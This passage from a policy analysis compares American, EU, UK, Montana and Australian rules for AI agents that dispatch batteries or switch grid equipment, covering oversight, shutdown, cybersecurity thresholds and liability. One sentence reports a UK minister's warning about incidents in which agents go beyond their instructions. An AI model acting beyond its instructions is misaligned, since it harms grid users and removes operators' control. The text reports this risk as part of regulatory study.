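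| AI Act, high-risk rules (EU) | Providers and users of AI safety components, any size | Human oversight, robustness, logs | 2 December 2027 | €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| NIS2, a cybersecurity directive (EU) | Energy companies of medium size and above, including aggregators | Manage cyber risks, report incidents | National laws due October 2024 | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
| Electricity cybersecurity code (EU) | Companies that national authorities list | Security controls, fast reports | In stages since June 2024 | Set by each country |
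| Cyber Resilience Act (EU) | Makers of connected products, any size | Secure design, updates, reports | Reports since September 2026, the rest from December 2027 | €15 million or 2.5% of turnover |
| Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (UK) | Companies that control 300 megawatts of consumers' devices, among others | Manage cyber risks, report incidents | Not yet law | £17 million or 4% of turnover, as introduced |

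Where the table gives both a sum and a share of worldwide turnover, the higher one is normally the limit.

### Certified people in American control rooms

NERC's reliability standards become binding under federal law once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. One standard requires the organisations that balance supply and demand or run the transmission grid to staff their real-time positions with people who hold a NERC certificate. An agent can't hold one, so it can't take over these positions. The standards also define an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel to change the state of equipment on the large grid.

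Neither rule requires a person to approve every command. Control rooms already use software that adjusts power stations' output every few seconds, and the operator is responsible for the result without approving each adjustment. An agent could arguably work the same way.

The regional reliability coordinator must review automatic schemes that open lines or disconnect generators before their owners put them into service or change how they work. NERC defines such a scheme as one that detects predetermined conditions and then takes corrective action. A language model that interprets the situation and chooses its own response fits this definition poorly, and reviewers would have trouble assessing a response that nobody had written down. This review is probably a bigger obstacle than the certificate for an agent meant to switch transmission lines on its own.

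The cybersecurity standards apply to a computer on the large grid if its failure or misuse could cause harm within 15 minutes. An agent that dispatches power stations every five minutes would meet that test. The California ISO's agents, which review outage requests for the next day, probably wouldn't. At the more important control centres, the utility must authorise each change to covered software and check that the change has not weakened security controls. That is difficult if the supplier runs the model on its own servers and updates it at will.

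All these duties fall on the registered company. A utility must consider its suppliers' security when buying from them, but the standards place no duty on the model's supplier.

NERC has also studied AI in real-time operations in a non-binding white paper. According to the American Public Power Association, the paper notes the large number of new products and the growing complexity of running the grid. Texas RE (2026), the body that enforces NERC's standards in Texas, described AI in a March briefing as applied statistics and computing "that supports human decisions". This fairly describes how utilities use AI now, but it doesn't limit how they may use it later.

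### Why NERC's rules miss most distributed energy

Congress gave FERC and NERC authority over the large interconnected grid and left local distribution to the states. Under NERC's general definition, a wind or solar farm belongs to the large grid if it connects at 100 kilovolts or more and has a total capacity above 75 megavolt-amperes (roughly 75 megawatts). A conventional power station also counts if it has a single generator above 20 megavolt-amperes.

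The farms in the Polish attack averaged about 40 megawatts, so most would have been too small for NERC's older registration category. FERC had already seen this gap in the United States, where the Blue Cut fire and later events involved many solar farms with no obligations to NERC. In November 2022, FERC ordered NERC to register smaller inverter-based plants. The new category covers plants that total at least 20 megavolt-amperes and connect at 60 kilovolts or higher, and NERC had until May 2026 to complete the registration. NERC estimates that the two categories together include nearly all the inverter-based capacity on the transmission grid.

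Home batteries connect at a few hundred volts, so both categories exclude them, however many one company controls. An aggregator with 4,000 megawatts of home batteries therefore has no duty under NERC's cybersecurity standards. Its failure would take more power off the grid than that of a control centre operating 1,500 megawatts of large power stations in one interconnection, yet the control centre has to meet NERC's medium level of requirements.

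Aggregators can nevertheless sell into the same markets as power stations. FERC's 2020 Order 2222 requires market operators to admit groups of small devices with as little as 100 kilowatts in total. States and utilities can set security terms in their own rules and connection agreements, but these vary from place to place. New York regulators see utilities' growing use of AI as a new risk to critical infrastructure, Utility Dive reports. Their inventory of how utilities use AI could at least show where agents have authority.

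### Montana's lost shutdown rule

Montana has one of the few American laws written for AI that controls infrastructure. Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly protects people's right to own and use computing technology, but one section applies when a "critical" AI system fully or partly controls a critical infrastructure facility. The two-sentence duty in Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) requires whoever uses the system to write a reasonable risk management policy and consider a recognised framework for it, such as NIST's.

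An earlier draft of the Montana Legislature's bill would have required much more. Users would have needed a way to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time, after considering what a full shutdown might disrupt. They would also have had to test their plans for running the facility without AI and review those plans every year. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* notes that lawmakers removed the shutdown requirement before the bill passed.

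The remaining policy requirement is weak because the policy is due only after the system is in use, and a plan the company has prepared under federal rules is enough. The Act sets no penalty and names no agency to check the policy. The shutdown requirement would have been more useful, because staff who can run a plant without its usual controls have limited the harm in many of the attacks on power and water systems.

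The definitions narrow the duty further. An AI system is critical if it makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but the Act doesn't define "consequential decision". It excludes AI that performs a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for someone else's assessment, as well as tools that answer questions or make recommendations in natural language, if they have an acceptable use policy that forbids unlawful content. The Act therefore doesn't cover an agent that only advises. It probably covers an agent that changes batteries' settings, if the batteries count as a critical infrastructure facility. The duty applies to the aggregator or utility that uses the agent, not to the company that supplies the model.

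### When is an agent high-risk under the EU's AI Act?

The high-risk uses of AI under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, include serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity, water, gas or heating. There is no minimum size, so in principle an agent managing 50 batteries could qualify as easily as one managing a national grid.

It is harder to decide whether an agent is a safety component. The EU AI Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function or whose failure would endanger people or property. The preamble is narrower. It describes systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to work, such as water pressure monitoring. An agent that watches for dangerous voltages fits both descriptions. An agent that dispatches batteries to earn money fits only the second part of the definition, and only if a bad dispatch could endanger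 people or property.

Adding a safety gate could even take the whole arrangement out of the category. The aggregator could argue that the gate performs the safety function and the agent is just an ordinary scheduling tool. A gate that only applies fixed rules written by people isn't AI under the Act's definition. Regulators may well reject this argument, because a faulty agent can still cause damage if its gate fails, and the conventional gate did fail in Xia's tests with false data.

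The Act also exempts AI that performs a narrow procedural task or only does preparatory work for a human assessment, provided it poses no significant risk. An agent that sorts outage requests for an analyst would be a good candidate for this exemption. Montana's exclusions use almost the same words.

If an agent counts as high-risk, people must be able to oversee it effectively while it runs. They need to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, and be able to override its output or stop it. The Act doesn't require them to approve each action. For some uses of remote biometric identification, however, it requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers therefore considered approval in advance and chose not to require it for infrastructure, so an agent may act alone if someone competent can intervene.

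A high-risk system must also withstand errors, faults and attempts to manipulate its data, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, but a utility could hold the supplier to the stated figure. The technical standards don't provide such a figure.

Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. An aggregator that turns a general language model into a safety component would become the provider of that system. It would also be the deployer, the Act's term for the user, who has to keep the agent's logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it. The company that developed the general model has lighter duties, such as giving technical documentation to those who build on it.

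The EU AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for this category of system, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved, because the Act's general start date has not changed.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also describes a grace period for systems already on the market when the duties begin. The Act generally applies to those systems only once their design changes significantly. Suppliers update agents often, and it is unclear which updates would count as significant. A utility that buys an agent in 2027 could therefore run it for some time without any of these protections, unless its contract requires them.

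### European cybersecurity law and the aggregator

The NIS2 directive explicitly covers companies that provide aggregation, demand response or energy storage, which no American standard does. A company usually has to comply if it has at least 50 staff, or if its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. Its management must approve the security measures and can be held liable for breaches. After a significant incident, the company must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72.

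Staff numbers are a poor measure of how much an aggregator can affect a grid. Software lets a company with 30 employees control hundreds of thousands of devices, and agents may let it operate with fewer people. Governments can designate smaller companies whose failure would have serious effects, but they must first identify those companies.

The EU's electricity cybersecurity code gets closer to measuring physical effects, because national authorities list the companies whose disruption could affect electricity flows between countries. The code can cover aggregators as well as grid operators. Listed companies must report a serious attack within four hours. The code took effect in June 2024, but its duties apply in stages as authorities draw up their lists and complete several rounds of risk assessment.

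Manufacturers have their own duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers inverters, home batteries and the remote services they need to perform their functions, which will often include the vendor's cloud. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and weaknesses that attackers are exploiting (Flack, 2026, *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze*). The rest of the Act, including requirements for secure design and security updates, applies from 11 December 2027. The Act will also cover an agent that a company sells as software, but generally not one that runs purely as an online service.

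Lithuania has gone further by barring companies from countries it regards as a threat to national security, chiefly China, from remotely controlling solar, wind and storage sites above 100 kilowatts. The ban took effect on 1 May 2025, and existing sites had an extra year to comply. It would stop a foreign manufacturer from switching off a solar farm the way Deye switched off inverters in 2024. But a 5-kilowatt home battery is far below the threshold, so the manufacturer could still control 10,000 of them.

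These laws mostly treat an agent as something an intruder might break into. They would make it harder to steal an aggregator's passwords or tamper with its software. If the agent makes a bad decision without any intrusion, there may be no security breach to prevent, though a serious interruption of service may still have to be reported.

European transmission operators must also train and certify the staff who run the grid in real time. As in the United States, the rule keeps people in the control room but does not require them to approve each command.

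### Britain's threshold of 300 megawatts

Britain has no cybersecurity law for companies that control consumers' devices, according to the UK government's *Large load controllers*. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would bring them under the regulations that already apply to large energy companies, if they can control at least 300 megawatts. The threshold counts the rated capacity of all the devices, so a company can't avoid it by using only some of them at a time. A company would need 60,000 home batteries of 5 kilowatts each to reach it, so the aggregator with 10,000 batteries is well below the threshold.

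A company above the threshold would have three months to notify the regulator. It would then have to take proportionate measures against security incidents and limit their effects. The energy department and Ofgem, the energy regulator, would supervise it jointly. In the government's example, an attack disables a company that manages 500 megawatts of demand, demand drops suddenly, and the grid's automatic reserves have to respond.

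The 300-megawatt threshold is stricter than the one in existing regulations, which generally cover electricity generators only at 2 gigawatts or more. The stricter threshold seems justified because devices controlled by one company could fail together from the same cause.

The Bill would also cover a company that acts for a load controller if the company can change or process the control signals and the controller has authorised it to do so. This could include a company that runs an agent for aggregators. If six aggregators with 50 megawatts each used the same agent, they would have 300 megawatts together, but none of them would be a large load controller. It is unclear from the government's description whether their shared supplier would be covered.

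Mondaq's *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* explains that regulators could use a separate power to designate a high-impact supplier as critical and give it similar security duties. They could also designate operators of essential services that are based abroad. A regulator that knew about the six aggregators could perhaps designate the company behind their agent as critical, or even the supplier of the model.

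Britain's position on AI in the Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill has changed within a year. The government introduced the Bill on 12 November 2025 (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). In February, an MP proposed amendments on AI but withdrew them after the minister called the Bill "technology-agnostic" and said that naming one source of risk would give it undue priority (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). In the Lords, Baroness Kidron and Lord Clement-Jones tabled an amendment to find out whether the Bill's digital services include AI agents and large language models, which suggests that the text doesn't make this clear (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*).

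By October the government had decided that AI did need separate treatment. The AI minister told Parliament that Britain must prepare for serious incidents in which agents go beyond their instructions (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). The minister promised a specialist team to respond to these incidents and said the government would consider how the Bill could better protect essential services. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment on AI security incidents, with details to be set in secondary legislation after a consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). The aim is to learn how such incidents happen and prevent repeats, which is different from requiring approval before an agent acts.

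None of this is in force. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to examine the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Bill would require a first incident report within 24 hours and a full one within 72, including for some significant security incidents that have not yet interrupted a service. This duty would have helped at the smaller Polish heat plant only if the staff had recognised the attack.

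The rules for load controllers also need secondary legislation, and companies may then get a transition period. The UK government's *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a consultation that opened in June, proposes the framework regulators would use to assess load controllers' security. The consultation is part of a wider programme for small devices such as car chargers and heat pumps. The programme also includes a planned licence for companies that control consumers' loads, which is meant to extend to companies too small for the Bill to cover.

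Until then, Ofgem's 2025 guidance on AI is the most specific British document for energy companies. It explains how existing duties apply to AI and creates no new ones. A licence holder stays responsible for what its AI does, and Ofgem can fine it up to 10% of its turnover for breaking licence conditions. That power does not currently cover aggregators without a licence or companies that only supply a model.

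Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act has a lower threshold, generally covering power stations of at least 30 megawatts that sell into a wholesale market. Owners must maintain a risk management programme and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. But like the American standards, the Act applies its threshold to individual stations, so it doesn't clearly cover a 50-megawatt fleet of home batteries.

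### Objections and replies

Companies have objected mostly to the cost and timing of new rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and ASML, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The European Commission first ruled out any delay, then proposed one in November. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* attributes the delay to missing technical standards and guidelines, which companies were supposed to have before the high-risk requirements applied. The complaint is fair, because a duty to make a system "robust" is hard to meet when nobody has agreed how to test it. But the delay also means that Europe will have no high-risk rules in force for the grid while agents are improving fast.

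American plant owners raised a similar objection to rules prompted by events like the Blue Cut fire. In July 2025, FERC approved a standard that requires inverter-based plants to stay connected through specified voltage and frequency disturbances. Owners had argued that some existing equipment couldn't do this without expensive replacement. The standard therefore exempts existing plants from voltage requirements their hardware can't meet, if the owner documents the limitation. This spares owners the cost, but grid operators must still plan for those plants to disconnect.

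The British government has responded to concerns about cost mainly by leaving out smaller companies, through a threshold for load controllers and an exemption for small providers of outsourced IT services. The energy department has also promised to consult on how long companies should have to prepare. *UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*, by the law firm CMS, recommends that companies compare their current practice with the new duties and revise supplier contracts before the law takes effect.

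Others object to the reach of the new British powers. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the October clause would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Townsend (2026) reports in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* that separate amendments would let ministers restrict risky technology suppliers. The worry about discretion is reasonable, since much of the detail would come later in secondary legislation. But if several aggregators depend on one foreign model, a regulator with no power over its supplier can examine only the aggregators, who may not know much about the model.

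### Who pays for an agent's mistake?

A fine goes to the state and doesn't compensate anyone for a blackout or a burnt-out appliance. In all these jurisdictions, the law treats an agent as a tool, so a company is legally responsible for its mistakes, and which company has to pay depends on what went wrong.

EU law makes aggregators financially responsible for the imbalances they cause, so the aggregator usually pays if an agent fails to deliver the power it promised. Suppose 3,000 of the 10,000 batteries stop an hour and a half early. The shortfall is 15 megawatts for 1.5 hours, or 22.5 megawatt-hours. At an imbalance price of €200 per megawatt-hour, the aggregator owes €4,500. This charge covers the missing energy, and it would be about the same even if a street lost power as a result. It therefore gives the aggregator only a weak reason to pay for independent meters or a better safety gate.

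In the United States, utilities' terms of service commonly limit claims for outages to cases of gross negligence, so customers who lose power may recover little compensation. A customer might argue that letting an untested agent switch lines was grossly negligent, but a utility that had followed official guidance would have a good defence, even though the guidance is voluntary.

The EU's new product liability directive offers the clearest way to hold the maker of an agent liable. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to private property and destroyed personal data without proving negligence, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the harm. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, so the supplier of the language model inside an agent could be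 too. Businesses can't claim under the directive, and it doesn't cover lost income from a blackout in which nothing was damaged. The Commission had also proposed a directive on fault-based claims involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025.

When a failure causes losses between companies, their contract determines who pays. Standard terms for language models commonly cap the supplier's liability at about what the customer paid over the previous year. An aggregator that spends €100,000 a year on a model could therefore recover at most about that much from its supplier, even if a bad update stopped its whole fleet and the utility claimed millions from the aggregator.
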